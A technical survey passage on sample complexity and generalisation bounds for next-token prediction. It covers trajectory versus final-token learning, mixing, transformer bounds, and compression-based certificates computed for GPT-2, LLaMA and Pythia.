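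Doron-Arad and colleagues use this effect to show that no general comparison is possible at equal accuracy. For long enough sequences and small enough ε, they construct a finite class in which trajectory learning needs more examples than single-step learning by a factor arbitrarily far above H/ε. In the same class, final-token learning needs more examples than trajectory learning by another such factor. This second gap arises because the opening tokens of every trajectory reveal a fact that affects the answer to one rare prompt, while final tokens reveal it only when that prompt comes up. Errors on other prompts already bring the total error close to ε, so a learner that gets the rare prompt wrong exceeds the limit. They tune these classes to the required accuracy and do not claim that natural classes behave this way.

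Trajectory learning with error ε never needs more examples than single-step learning with the smaller error ε/H. This follows from the earlier reduction of whole sequences to random single positions, because the KL divergence of the final token cannot exceed that of the whole sequence.

The factor 1/H is necessary in general. Consider a rule that outputs zeros, with a small probability at each step of switching to ones for the rest of the sequence. With H = 1,000, the final token is 1 in 63% of cases if this probability is 0.1%, and in 71% if it is 0.125%. If the learner assumes 0.1% and the true probability is 0.125%, the error is 0.00003 nats at a step before the first 1 but 0.015 nats on the final token, about 500 times as large.

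Final tokens can also replace trajectories, but more examples are needed. If n trajectories are enough for error ε/24, then 40H(n + 1)/ε final tokens are enough for error ε. The learner takes n prompts and fills in the hidden tokens in every possible way, which gives 2^(nH) versions, one of them correct. It runs the trajectory learner on each version and repeats the process twice with new prompts for reliability. It then combines the resulting predictors with the mixture method, which needs data in proportion to the logarithm of their number, or about nH. The argument concerns only the amount of data, because the computation is infeasible.

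### The logistic case

The random counterpart of a linear threshold is a logistic rule, which adds a constant to a weighted sum of the last d bits and converts the result s into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the next token is 1. With H = d², Doron-Arad and colleagues find that trajectory learning needs at most order d/ε examples and final-token learning needs order d²/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound for final tokens follows from the threshold result, and has the same tiny constant, because a logistic rule with very large weights behaves almost deterministically.

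Maximum likelihood is computationally efficient when the learner sees full trajectories, as it is for other autoregressive linear models. When the learner sees only final tokens, no polynomial-time learner exists if learning parity with noise is hard. Rohatgi and colleagues use the same assumption in their lower bound for misspecified classes. Here the class is well-specified, and the difficulty comes entirely from the hidden steps.

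The proof makes a logistic rule compute a noisy parity. The prompt contains m bits, and the weights select a hidden subset of them. At each step j from 1 to m, the rule almost surely outputs 1 if at least j of the selected bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. The last step adds these m tokens with alternating signs. The sum is 1 if the number of selected ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, three selected ones give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The last token is this parity with some noise. Finding the subset from the noisy parity alone is believed to be infeasible, but a learner that sees the trajectory can read off the number of selected ones and find the subset from such counts by solving an easy linear problem.

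No known algorithm combines the two advantages of trajectories, the d/ε rate and efficient computation. The estimator that achieves d/ε has no known efficient implementation. Maximum likelihood can be efficient, but the number of trajectories proven to suffice for it is of order d²/ε up to logarithmic factors, the same as for final tokens. Whether a polynomial-time learner can reach d/ε is an open question.

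VC dimension is a poor guide to how hard random rules are to learn. A logistic rule gives a yes-or-no answer to every prompt if we ask only whether the final token is more likely to be 1 than 0. Doron-Arad and colleagues proved that for some extremely large H, the VC dimension of these answers is exponential in d, compared with at most order d² for deterministic thresholds. The probabilities in their construction are very close to 1/2, so a learner that always predicts 1/2 may get many of the yes-or-no answers wrong and still have a small KL divergence.

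## Bounds for dependent tokens and for transformers

Most of the bounds so far treat each whole sequence as one observation, which may waste data. For the class of networks with one million 8-bit parameters, 555 million observations are enough to bound h² by 0.01. With documents of 1,000 tokens as the observations, this takes 555 billion tokens. If each token counted as an observation, 555,000 documents would be enough, although the bound would then apply to predicting one token instead of a whole document. Yüksel, who works on generalisation from sequential data, describes the aim as replacing error bounds f(n) with bounds f(n, H) that depend on both the number of sequences n and their length H.

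Tokens cannot always be counted as independent samples, as the collection of all-English and all-French documents showed. A bound that uses the number of tokens as its sample size therefore needs an assumption about how they depend on one another, usually mixing.

### How fast a source forgets

A source mixes if its distant future hardly depends on its present. For example, suppose a source outputs 0 or 1, switches to the other value with probability q at each step, and otherwise repeats itself. This is a Markov chain, because the next token depends only on the current one. If one copy starts at 0 and another at 1, the total variation distance between their distributions after t steps is |1 − 2q|ᵗ. The mixing time τ(ε) is the first t at which this distance is at most ε. For ε = ¼, it is 1 step if q = 0.5 (independent coin tosses), 7 steps if q = 0.1 and 693 steps if q = 0.001.

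Slow mixing reduces the effective sample size. H tokens from this chain estimate the share of 1s about as precisely as Hq/(1 − q) independent tokens would. A million tokens are equivalent to about 111,000 independent ones if q = 0.1, but only about 1,000 if q = 0.001.

It does much less harm to prediction, as Wharton's *Next-Symbol Prediction Without Mixing*, the abstract of a statistics talk, points out. Suppose that q is one in a million and the learner sees a thousand 0s in a row. The learner cannot estimate q and has no data on what follows a 1. But if it gives another 0 a probability of 99.9%, its KL divergence on the next token is only 0.001 nats.

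*Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (2021) studies this problem, in which a learner sees one trajectory and predicts the next state, with error measured by KL divergence. Applying the mixture method token by token to a single sequence gives a simple guarantee. Suppose the two states can have different chances of switching. Laplace's rule adds one to the count of each outcome before turning counts into probabilities, which is equivalent to averaging over all possible values of each chance. However slowly the chain mixes, the rule's total log loss on H tokens exceeds that of the true chain by at most 2 ln((H + 1)/2). For a million tokens, this is a total of 26 nats, or 0.000026 per token.

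This guarantee applies to a learner that keeps updating as it processes text. Maximum-likelihood training produces a fixed model that is then used on new text, where mixing matters again.

### Contexts in the training text and in new text

*On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction* (Yüksel and Flammarion, 2025) analyses the fixed model for Markov chains of order r, in which the next token depends on the last r tokens. A language model with a context window of r tokens generates text this way. The paper assumes that the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, are bounded and change at a limited rate. The error on contexts in the training text (in-sample error) falls at the optimal rate in the number of tokens, while the error on new text (out-of-sample error) has an extra term that depends on mixing.

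For a finite, well-specified class, a small change to the proof of the Hellinger theorem shows why in-sample error needs no mixing. Let hₜ² be the squared Hellinger distance between the next-token distributions of a candidate π and the source P, given the tokens that actually precede position t. Given those tokens, the average of √(π/P) for the next token is 1 − hₜ². Divide each token's square-root ratio by this average and multiply the results over the whole training set. The product has average 1, because each factor does, whatever came before it. Markov's inequality and the union bound then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood model satisfies

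sum of hₜ² over all nH training tokens ≤ ln(|Π|/δ).

For the million-parameter class and 555 billion tokens, the average per token is at most 0.00001, even if each token from the source depends on all the earlier tokens in the document. Token-level certificates for real language models are based on similar reasoning.

However, the sum covers only contexts that occurred in training. If a single training sequence from the slow chain never leaves state 0, the in-sample error can be tiny although the model has learned nothing about what follows a 1, and half of all new sequences start in state 1. Faster mixing would take the training sequence through both states. More sequences would also help, since ten independent ones include both states with a probability of at least 99.8%.

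Yüksel and Flammarion's rates depend on the complexity of the model class, so they need not grow exponentially with r. Rates for the classical r-gram estimator, which counts how often each token followed each sequence of r tokens, do grow exponentially. With a vocabulary of 1,000 and r = 5, the estimator's table has 10¹⁵ rows, while a model in which each of the last five tokens adds its own score to each candidate has only 5 million weights. Yüksel and Flammarion also discuss rates that do not depend on mixing, and Yüksel credits the paper with a looser condition called rephrasability.

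### Mixing and mutual information

Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, bound the gap between training loss and true loss for n independent Markov sequences of length H. The model class need not contain the source. Their sharper bound is

expected gap ≤ (2M + ln V) √(τI / 2nH).

Here M limits the size of the logits, V is the vocabulary size, and I is the mutual information between the training data and the trained model, which is at most ln|Π| for a finite class. The constant τ is the smallest value of τ(ε) × ((2 − ε)/(1 − ε))² over all ε. It is 4 for independent tokens, 28 for the two-state chain with q = 0.1, and about 3,100 for q = 0.001. Getting the same bound therefore takes about 775 times as many tokens when q = 0.001 as when the tokens are independent.

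If predictions use the last r tokens, the bound depends on how quickly blocks of r tokens mix. Each token stays in the block for r steps, so τ is at least 4r even when the tokens are independent. For the million-parameter class with 555 billion independent tokens, M = 5, V = 8,000 and r = 100, the gap is at most 0.85 nats per token.

The paper also states a version that measures mixing on single tokens and has 2M(1 + 2r) + ln V in front of the root. In the same example it gives 9.0 nats, about the loss of random guessing. This version can also fail when r is 2 or more. One example is a source that tosses two coins and then repeats the two results forever. Neighbouring tokens are independent, so the paper's definition gives a mixing time of one step, even though the first two tokens determine all later ones. A model trained on one sequence, 0101…, can predict it well and still fail on 0000…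 and 1111…. The gap then stays large as H grows, while the bound shrinks to zero. If mixing is measured on pairs of tokens instead, the mixing time is infinite and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

Mutual information can be infinite when training is deterministic and the weights are continuous. Kavian and colleagues therefore replace the trained model with a coarser copy whose generalisation gap is nearly the same, and count only the information in the copy. They build the copy by projecting the weights onto a few random directions and adding noise.

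This gives explicit bounds for a margin loss. A model's lead on a token is the log of the ratio between its probability for the correct token and its probability for the strongest rival. For a chosen margin θ, the bound compares the share of new tokens with a lead below −θ/2 to the share of training tokens with a lead below θ/2. For a single self-attention layer whose weight norms are limited by a constant C, the expected difference is at most of order

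(C⁴r/θ²) √(τ ln(rVnH) / nH).

For a linear model, C²r² replaces C⁴r. Because τ is at least 4r, the attention bound grows at least like r^1.5, so doubling the context takes about eight times as many tokens to keep the bound the same. Margin loss suits only tasks with one right token, since on ordinary text even a perfect model would often score another token above the one that came next.

Kavian and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, with contexts of 2 to 128 tokens. Longer contexts lowered both training and test loss over most of the range, but lowered training loss more. On hourly temperature readings from electrical equipment, rounded to 20 levels, test loss fell from about 0.82 with 2 readings of context to 0.73 with about 32, then rose slightly. The gap between training and test loss grew from about 0.07 to about 0.17. The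 widening gap agrees with the theory, but a longer context also gives a model more to memorise, so these runs cannot isolate the effect of slow mixing.

### Infinite memory through a small state

A source can depend on its entire past and still be simple. Suppose the next token is a 1 with probability ¼ + ½s, where s is a running average of all earlier tokens, updated as 0.99 × old average + 0.01 × new token. A Markov approximation that covers 99% of the average's weight needs the last 459 tokens, which gives 2⁴⁵⁹ possible contexts, but the current value of s is enough to determine the distribution of all future tokens.

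Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states*, study sources with such a summary, called a predictive state. The state must be enough to predict the next token, and the new state must be computable from the old state and the new token. They prove that any state with both properties is enough to predict the whole future. The second property is essential. For example, if a source produces A or B, then x, then the first letter again, a state that omits the first letter can still predict x, but it can't then be updated to predict the third token.

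The learner does not observe the state, so the method identifies each state by its predictions of the next few observations. It takes cosines of randomly weighted sums of these observations and uses the expected value of each cosine given the past. If the state has p dimensions, 2p + 1 of these expected values almost surely distinguish any two states, so three are enough for the running average, whose state has one dimension. The theorem assumes that different states give different distributions over the next few observations, and requires the set of states and the way these distributions depend on the state to be regular enough. In practice, a recurrent network estimates the expected values from the past, and a second network turns them into a distribution for the next observation.

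Their analysis suggests that learning is faster when the state has fewer dimensions, whatever the length of the memory. They tested the method on synthetic data and data from the worm *C. elegans*, but not on text. The state of a novel would have to record every name and event that a later sentence might mention, so its dimension may not be low.

### Rademacher complexity and masked attention

The basic Hellinger theorem makes no assumption about architecture. Bounds specific to transformers need a measure of how rich a set of functions attention layers can produce. One common measure is Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Each of n examples zᵢ is given a random sign εᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value, over these signs, of the largest average of εᵢ f(zᵢ) that any function f in the class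 achieves. It is 0 for a single function and 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the examples.

The expected largest gap between true and training loss in the class is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. For the class of 2¹⁰⁰ rules and 10,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.059, so this bound is similar to the finite-class bound. Unlike VC dimension, Rademacher complexity applies directly to log loss, and it can account for the inputs that actually occurred. A covering number gives an upper bound on Rademacher complexity.

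*On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies both tools to a transformer with many layers and attention heads. It splits the network into the layers that build a representation of the text and the final layer that turns it into token probabilities. The network's complexity is at most a weighted sum of the two parts' complexities, so one can replace the final layer for a new task without redoing the rest of the analysis.

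In masked attention, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If all attention scores lie between −c and c, each attention weight of the token at position j is at most e^(2c)/j. These weights sum to 1, so their squares sum to at most e^(2c)/j. Over all H positions, the total is at most e^(2c) × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/H), which grows only like ln H. For 512 tokens, the sum in brackets is 6.8.

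Depth could cause more trouble, because each layer can magnify the previous layer's errors. If each of 24 layers magnifies them tenfold, the cover has to be 10²⁴ times finer. Li and colleagues bound the logarithm of the covering number by a multiple of the number of parameters Θ, and this multiple grows only logarithmically with the precision of the cover. The magnification therefore adds about 55, the natural logarithm of 10²⁴, to the logarithmic factor instead of multiplying it by 10²⁴. Some earlier transformer bounds grew exponentially with depth.

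Their bound on the excess log loss has the form

√(Θ/nH) + 1/√n + 1/√H + discrepancy,

up to constants and further factors. The sequences are independent, and the tokens within each are φ-mixing: what happened up to some point changes the probability of any event k or more tokens later by at most φ(k), which shrinks rapidly as k grows. Each sequence may have its own distribution, so a French document can mix within French. The discrepancy measures how much these distributions differ.

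The first term also contains the network's width and number of attention heads. For a model with 29 million parameters, width 512 and 8 heads, this term falls below 1 only after about 119 billion tokens, even if we ignore another factor for depth.

The third term does not shrink as the number of sequences grows. If each token's loss is at most 10 nats and each sequence has 1,000 tokens, the term is at least 0.43 nats at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues conclude that good generalisation needs long sequences as well as many of them. But this floor comes from the proof, because the average losses of independent sequences are bounded, so their random fluctuations cancel as n grows, whatever H is. The discrepancy term can be larger still. If half the documents are French and "the" makes up 6% of the tokens in the English half, the discrepancy term is at least 1.2 nats.

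The experiments measure perplexity, which is e raised to the loss per token. On test sequences of 512 tokens, a small model trained on sequences of that length had a perplexity of 1.49, while the same architecture trained on 64-token sequences had a perplexity of 316,024. Random guessing would give 6,400. The second model had a perplexity of 1.10 on 64-token tests, so it failed on the longer ones because it had never trained on later positions. The bound does not cover this comparison because it assumes that training and test sequences have the same length. Runs on 50%, 75% and 100% of the training sequences are closer to its setting, and their perplexities were 3.17, 1.95 and 1.49. Values this close to 1 are implausible for ordinary Chinese text and may reflect padding or repeated material.

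### A model of text with two factors

Mixing treats the dependence between tokens as noise that wastes data. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, instead model one cause of it. Each document has a hidden context, such as friends meeting in a bar, which makes "beer" more likely after "ordered a". Other regularities hold in every document, such as the fact that "nice" can follow "the weather was" but "cat" can't. In their model, the probability of token w is proportional to the exponential of

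g(last r₁ tokens) · φ₁(w) + h(last r₂ tokens) · φ₂(w).

The function g is the same for all documents, and the source draws a new h for each one. The embeddings φ₁ and φ₂ represent tokens as lists of m₁ and m₂ numbers, with similar words close together. Both g and h are smooth, so similar contexts have similar continuations.

Without such structure, a learner can only count which tokens follow each sequence of r tokens. A given sequence appears on average H/Vʳ times in a document, which limits the error to about Vʳ/H at best. The paper cites a stronger lower bound of Vʳ⁺¹/H, up to logarithmic factors, which fits the need to learn V next-token probabilities after each sequence. With 30,000 words and r = 2, there are 900 million possible pairs, far more than any document contains. Other documents don't help if each has its own unrelated rule.

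With the two-factor structure, a suitably sized transformer trained by maximum likelihood has an expected KL divergence on the next token of at most order

V/n + n^(−a) + H^(−b) + V^(−c),

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning the embeddings, the second that of learning the shared function g, and the third that of inferring the document's own function h. The last arises because words are separate points and not a continuum. If β₁ and β₂ measure the smoothness of g and h, the exponents are

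- a = 2β₁ / (2β₁ + m₁r₁)
- b = 2β₂ / (2β₂ + (m₂ − 1)r₂)
- c = 2β₂ / (m₂ − 1)

So documents serve as the observations for learning what all texts share, and tokens for learning what is specific to one text. Both terms shrink slowly, though. With ten-dimensional embeddings, two tokens of context for each function and β₁ = β₂ = 1, halving the second term requires 2,048 times as many documents, and halving the third requires documents 1,024 times as long.

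The third term falls with document length even though the model is fixed and is not trained on the new document. The proof constructs a transformer that estimates h as it processes the document. One attention layer collects the recent tokens at each position, and the next layers compute g and correct for its influence. A second attention layer then finds earlier positions in the document whose contexts resemble the current one and averages what followed them, with more weight on closer matches. This weighted average is called the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, and the softmax in attention computes weights of this kind. Including less similar contexts gives the model more matches to average but blurs the differences between them.

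Kong and colleagues bound the estimation error using covering numbers based on the size of the weights, because the VC dimension of attention layers with exponentials is hard to control. Their bound on the covering number does not depend on H.

The model leaves out much of real text because its scores are bounded. If they lie between −M and M, no next-token probability can exceed e^(2M)/V. With M = 2 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit is 0.11%, so even "was" after "Yesterday, the weather" would be unlikely. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that real next-token distributions concentrate on few tokens and offer the model as a starting point for analysis. They also compute the loss only on the last token of each document, whereas real training uses every token. The theorem, like the others on maximum likelihood, assumes a perfect optimiser. It is an open problem whether g can be learned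 at a faster rate that also improves with H.

Inferring a rule from the text so far, without changing the weights, is a form of in-context learning. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025) attributes this ability to generalisation in pre-training and supports the explanation with PAC-Bayes bounds. Like Zhang's analysis of maximum likelihood, these bounds replace ln|Π| with a KL divergence from a prior. The complexity term is therefore small when training stays close to a good prior, even in a very large network.

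The table compares the main results, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Unit of data | Dependence assumption | Model class | Error measure | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yüksel and Flammarion | Token | Markov chain of order r; mixing for new text | Bounded logits that change at a limited rate | Next-token prediction error | Optimal in the number of tokens in-sample; extra mixing term out-of-sample |
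| Kavian and colleagues, log loss | Token, discounted for slow mixing | Independent Markov sequences that mix | Any with bounded logits | Gap between training and true loss | √(τI/nH) |
| Kavian and colleagues, margin loss | Token, discounted for slow mixing | Independent Markov sequences that mix | One self-attention layer | Gap in margin loss | (C⁴r/θ²) √(τ/nH) |
| Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi | Token in one long sequence | Stationary source with a finite-dimensional predictive state | Recurrent network plus a density network | Error in the next-step distribution | Faster for states with fewer dimensions |
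| Li and colleagues | Sequence and token | Independent sequences with φ-mixing tokens | Masked transformer with bounded weights | Excess log loss | √(Θ/nH) + 1/√n + 1/√H + discrepancy |
| Kong and colleagues | Document for shared rules, token for context | Independent documents from the two-factor model | Transformer with clipped logits | KL divergence on the last token | V/n + n^(−a) + H^(−b) + V^(−c) |

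## Bounds computed for trained language models

A model with 70 billion parameters of 4 bits each takes 280 billion bits, or 194 billion nats, to describe. Suppose it is trained on 15 trillion tokens, split into 1.83 billion sequences of 8,192 tokens. The Hellinger theorem for finite classes then gives h² ≤ 106, which is useless because h² never exceeds 1. But the same description length divided by the number of tokens, rather than sequences, is only 0.013 nats per token.

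Researchers who compute bounds for real models have therefore looked for shorter descriptions of the models and for proofs in which every token counts as an observation. They have also dropped the assumption that the model class contains the true source. Their bounds limit the gap between training loss and true loss. Adding this limit to the measured training loss gives a certificate, an upper bound on the true loss that holds with a stated probability, such as 95%.

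### Charging each model for its own description

The finite-class bound charges every model the logarithm of the class size. A compression bound charges each model for the length of its own description, as follows:

1. Before seeing the data, fix a code that gives each model π a string of L(π) bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. For four models, the strings could be 0, 10, 110 and 111.
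2. Give each model a prior weight of 2^(−L(π)). For any code of this kind the weights add up to at most 1. Here they are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛.
3. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model separately, and allow it a failure probability of δ times its weight.
4. Add up the failure probabilities. By the union bound, the total is at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

true loss ≤ training loss + B √[ (L(π) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ],

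where B is the width of the range in which the loss can lie. Zhang's weighted bounds for maximum likelihood rest on the same idea. The class can be infinite, and a huge network is cheap if a short program reproduces its weights. Developers may use the training data to search for a model with both a low loss and a short code, because the bound holds for all models at once. Only the code has to be independent of the data.

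PAC-Bayes bounds also cover learners that pick a model at random. For these learners, the KL divergence of their distribution over models from the prior replaces L(π) ln 2. If 1,024 models with equally long codes do equally well, picking one of them uniformly at random makes this term 10 bits smaller than always picking the same one.

For log loss, B is infinite unless the predicted probabilities have a positive lower bound. Prediction smoothing provides one by replacing each predicted probability p with (1 − α)p + α/V, where V is the vocabulary size. The loss on any token is then at most ln(V/α), and smoothing raises it by at most −ln(1 − α). With V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, the maximum loss is 13.1 nats, B is 13.0 and the added loss is at most 0.11 nats. A smaller α reduces the added loss but raises the maximum. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the bound on the gap is 95 nats per token if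 whole sequences are the observations, whereas uniform guessing has a loss of only 10.8 nats per token.

### The first certificates, for whole documents

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language-model pre-training. Each observation was a document from OpenWebText, a public collection of web text with about 9 billion tokens, and its loss was the average log loss per token.

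OpenWebText has roughly 8 million documents. With B = 13, a gap of 1 nat allows a code of about 137,000 bits. The model, GPT-2 small, has 124 million parameters, so the code can use only about one bit for every 900 parameters. Rounding finished weights cannot compress the model this much, so Lotfi and colleagues built the compression into training. Their method, SubLoRA, starts from random weights, which a short seed can reproduce. It restricts the total change in each selected weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a 768 × 768 matrix, this can reduce 589,824 numbers to 6,144. A fixed random projection then generates the entries of the thin matrices from a still shorter list of numbers, and only that list, coarsely rounded, needs to be stored.

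The table gives the results for GPT-2 small in nats per token.

| Training method | Certified bound | Loss on held-out text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SubLoRA | 8.40 | 7.29 |
| Thin matrices only | 9.07 | 7.77 |
| Random projection only | 10.11 | 9.60 |
| Ordinary training | 49.05 | 3.01 |
| Uniform guessing | 10.82 | 10.82 |

The model with the best bound performs poorly and often generates ungrammatical text. The ordinary model predicts far better, but its bound is vacuous. A vacuous bound therefore does not show that a model generalises badly.

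Lotfi and colleagues measured the training loss on a random sample of 10,000 documents. This cut the computation from three days on eight processors to 45 minutes on one, but added about 0.16 nats to the bound at 95% confidence. When they shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse, and the one on the share of wrong top predictions became vacuous. The bounds therefore depend on structure in the text.

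For larger versions of GPT-2, with 354 to 849 million parameters, the bounds lay between 8.28 and 8.39 nats. Lotfi and colleagues took this as evidence against the claim that larger models are merely better at repeating their training data. This evidence is weak because the improvement over the smallest model is at most 0.12 nats and does not grow consistently with size, although the larger models also received less tuning. Models this compressed also have little capacity to memorise anything.

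### Tokens as observations

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows observations to depend on one another. For a fixed model and position in the training text, the source determines an expected loss on the next token, given the context. The expected loss minus the actual loss is zero on average, whatever the context. These differences form a martingale difference sequence, and Azuma's inequality bounds their average in the way that Hoeffding's does for independent quantities. The rest of the proof stays the same, with the number of tokens, nH, in place of n.

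For the 70-billion-parameter model, the bound on the gap falls from 95 to 1.05 nats. The bound applies to a loss averaged over contexts that occurred in training, with only the next token redrawn, as in Yüksel and Flammarion's in-sample error. The proof therefore needs no mixing assumption.

The larger sample also allows a longer description of the model for the same gap. With 9 billion tokens, a gap of 1 nat allows 154 million bits, or 1.2 bits per parameter for GPT-2 small, which makes it realistic to round the weights after training. Lotfi and colleagues did this with published GPT-2 models, and used versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 with 2 bits per weight.

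| Model | Text | Certified bound (nats per token) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens | 5.27 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | OpenWebText | 5.89 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | 7.26 |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion | Amber, 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.97 |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | Amber | 3.13 |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | Amber | 4.26 |

Uniform guessing gives a loss of 10.8 nats with GPT-2's vocabulary and 10.4 with LLaMA's. The last figure comes from the paper's full list of results. Its shorter table gives 4.43 nats for the 70-billion-parameter model, but the error rates beside that figure match the chat version's.

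These were the first certificates for models that write fluent text and were used in practice. They were still far from the actual loss, which for GPT-2 small was 3.01 nats on held-out data after ordinary training in the document-level experiments. They also get worse as models grow if the data stay fixed. With α = 0.1, the gap term is about 0.8 nats for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 2.5 nats for the 70-billion-parameter one, and this increase outweighs the larger model's better fit.

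To find out how much skill a bound of 5.27 nats represents, Lotfi and colleagues compared GPT-2 with tables that record how often each token follows the previous k tokens. They also trained versions of GPT-2 with a context of only k tokens.

| Tokens of context | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bound for GPT-2 (nats) | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Bound for frequency table (nats) | 7.8 | 7.3 | 10.6 | 15.5 | – |

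The tables grow too fast with context length to give competitive bounds beyond one token, so word frequencies cannot explain GPT-2's bound. But a model given four tokens of context gets almost the same bound as one given 1,024, so the bound is weak evidence that GPT-2 uses long contexts well.

In a separate experiment on the link between short codes and patterns, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on integer sequences, some generated by short arithmetic expressions and others random. As the researchers rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences much sooner than the regular ones.

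### Using the variance of the loss

Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss, although losses near the 13-nat cap are rare. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives an inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies on the training data.

Let X be the model's loss on the next token and m its expected value under the true source. Let Y be the loss the model itself would predict, which is the entropy of its distribution for that token. Define v(x) = x − ln(1 + x), which is close to x²/2 when x is small. For any t > 0 that keeps 1 + t(Y − X) positive,

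exp[ t(m − X) − v(t(Y − X)) ] = exp[ t(m − Y) ] × (1 + t(Y − X)).

Averaging over the next token turns X into m on the right-hand side. Since 1 + x never exceeds eˣ, the average is at most 1. As in the proof for in-sample error, we multiply these factors over all tokens and apply Markov's inequality and a union bound, here the weighted one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average of (m − X) ≤ c/t + average of v(t(Y − X))/t.

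Here c is (L(π) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/nH, the code length in nats per token. If the losses stay close to their expected values under the model, the last term is small even for the largest allowed t, and the gap is roughly proportional to c. Azuma's bound is proportional to √c, which is much larger than c when c is small. The value of t has to be fixed in advance, but trying 1,000 values adds only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats to the whole code length.

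Together with prediction smoothing at α ≈ c/(1 + c), this leads to

true loss ≤ training loss + c ln V + √(2c) + Σ√c + rounding error,

where Σ measures how much the losses vary. The true loss is again an average over training contexts. Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, about the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Then c is about 1/9, and the four terms are roughly 1.2, 0.5, 0.03 and 0.1 nats, a total of 1.8. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the certificate is about 3.8. Azuma's inequality would give a gap of about 3.1 nats with the same code. For the 70-billion-parameter model, which has over 200 tokens per parameter, the gap falls from 1.05 nats to about 0.34, leaving aside the rounding error.

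Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They used versions trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and rounded the weights to 4 bits. They left out the largest model (12 billion parameters) because its weights did not round properly. Across the remaining models, the bound fell as size increased. Their fitted curve for Σ is 0.27 + 8337 N^(−0.54), where N is the number of parameters. This gives 0.75 at 70 million parameters and 0.31 at 6.9 billion.

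However, most of the certified gap did not shrink. At 4 bits and 20 tokens per parameter, c is 0.14 for every model size, so c ln V + √(2c) stays at 2.0 nats. The drop in Σ removes less than 0.2 nats over the range of sizes, according to the fitted curve. The gap can vanish with scale only if larger models need fewer bits per parameter.

### Codes that replay the training

A code for a trained model can contain the information needed to repeat the training instead of a list of the weights. In prequential coding, the sender and receiver start from the same untrained model. The sender compresses the first batch of data with this model, the receiver decodes it, and both train on it. They repeat this with each batch until the receiver has the trained model. The code length is the sum of the model's losses on each batch before training on it, regardless of the number of parameters.

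This code also encodes everything unpredictable in the data. At 3 nats per token, 2 billion tokens take 8.7 billion bits. For a model with 100 million parameters, that is 87 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits it takes to store a weight at full precision. To isolate what the model had learned, Finzi and colleagues subtracted the final model's loss on the same data. For Pythia, the remainder grew roughly like √N, where N is the number of parameters. At that rate, it would become smaller than a code that stores each weight in 4 bits somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters. But the remainder is only an estimate of information content, and nobody can reconstruct a model from it, so a bound that uses it is not a certificate.

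Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, supplied a valid code that avoids most of the cost. It describes a student model, which trains on text of its own that a teacher model selects:

1. The student generates numbered candidate batches from a random seed known to the receiver.
2. The teacher accepts one of them, by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random draw from the teacher's own distribution.
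3. The sender records the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The student trains on that batch, while the teacher trains on real text. Then the process repeats.

The receiver can regenerate each accepted batch from its number and repeat the student's training without the teacher. If the teacher gives a batch eight times the probability that the student does, finding one like it takes about eight candidates, so its number takes about 3 bits. On average, each step takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student. This number is close to zero when the two agree, however unpredictable the text. The saving resembles that of PAC-Bayes, since the code only has to convey some sample from the teacher, rather than a particular one.

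Qiu and colleagues shorten the code further by averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removes noise the student would otherwise have to follow. They also periodically reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it on real text until its loss returns to its level before the reset. The student is not updated during this retraining, so the retraining adds nothing to the code.

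Writing out the code is infeasible, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence and each batch contains more than 100,000 tokens, but a bound only requires that the code exists. Qiu and colleagues instead sample directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. The code's exact length is random, but in a run with 100 million parameters they estimated a 99% probability that it would be within 1% of the computed length.

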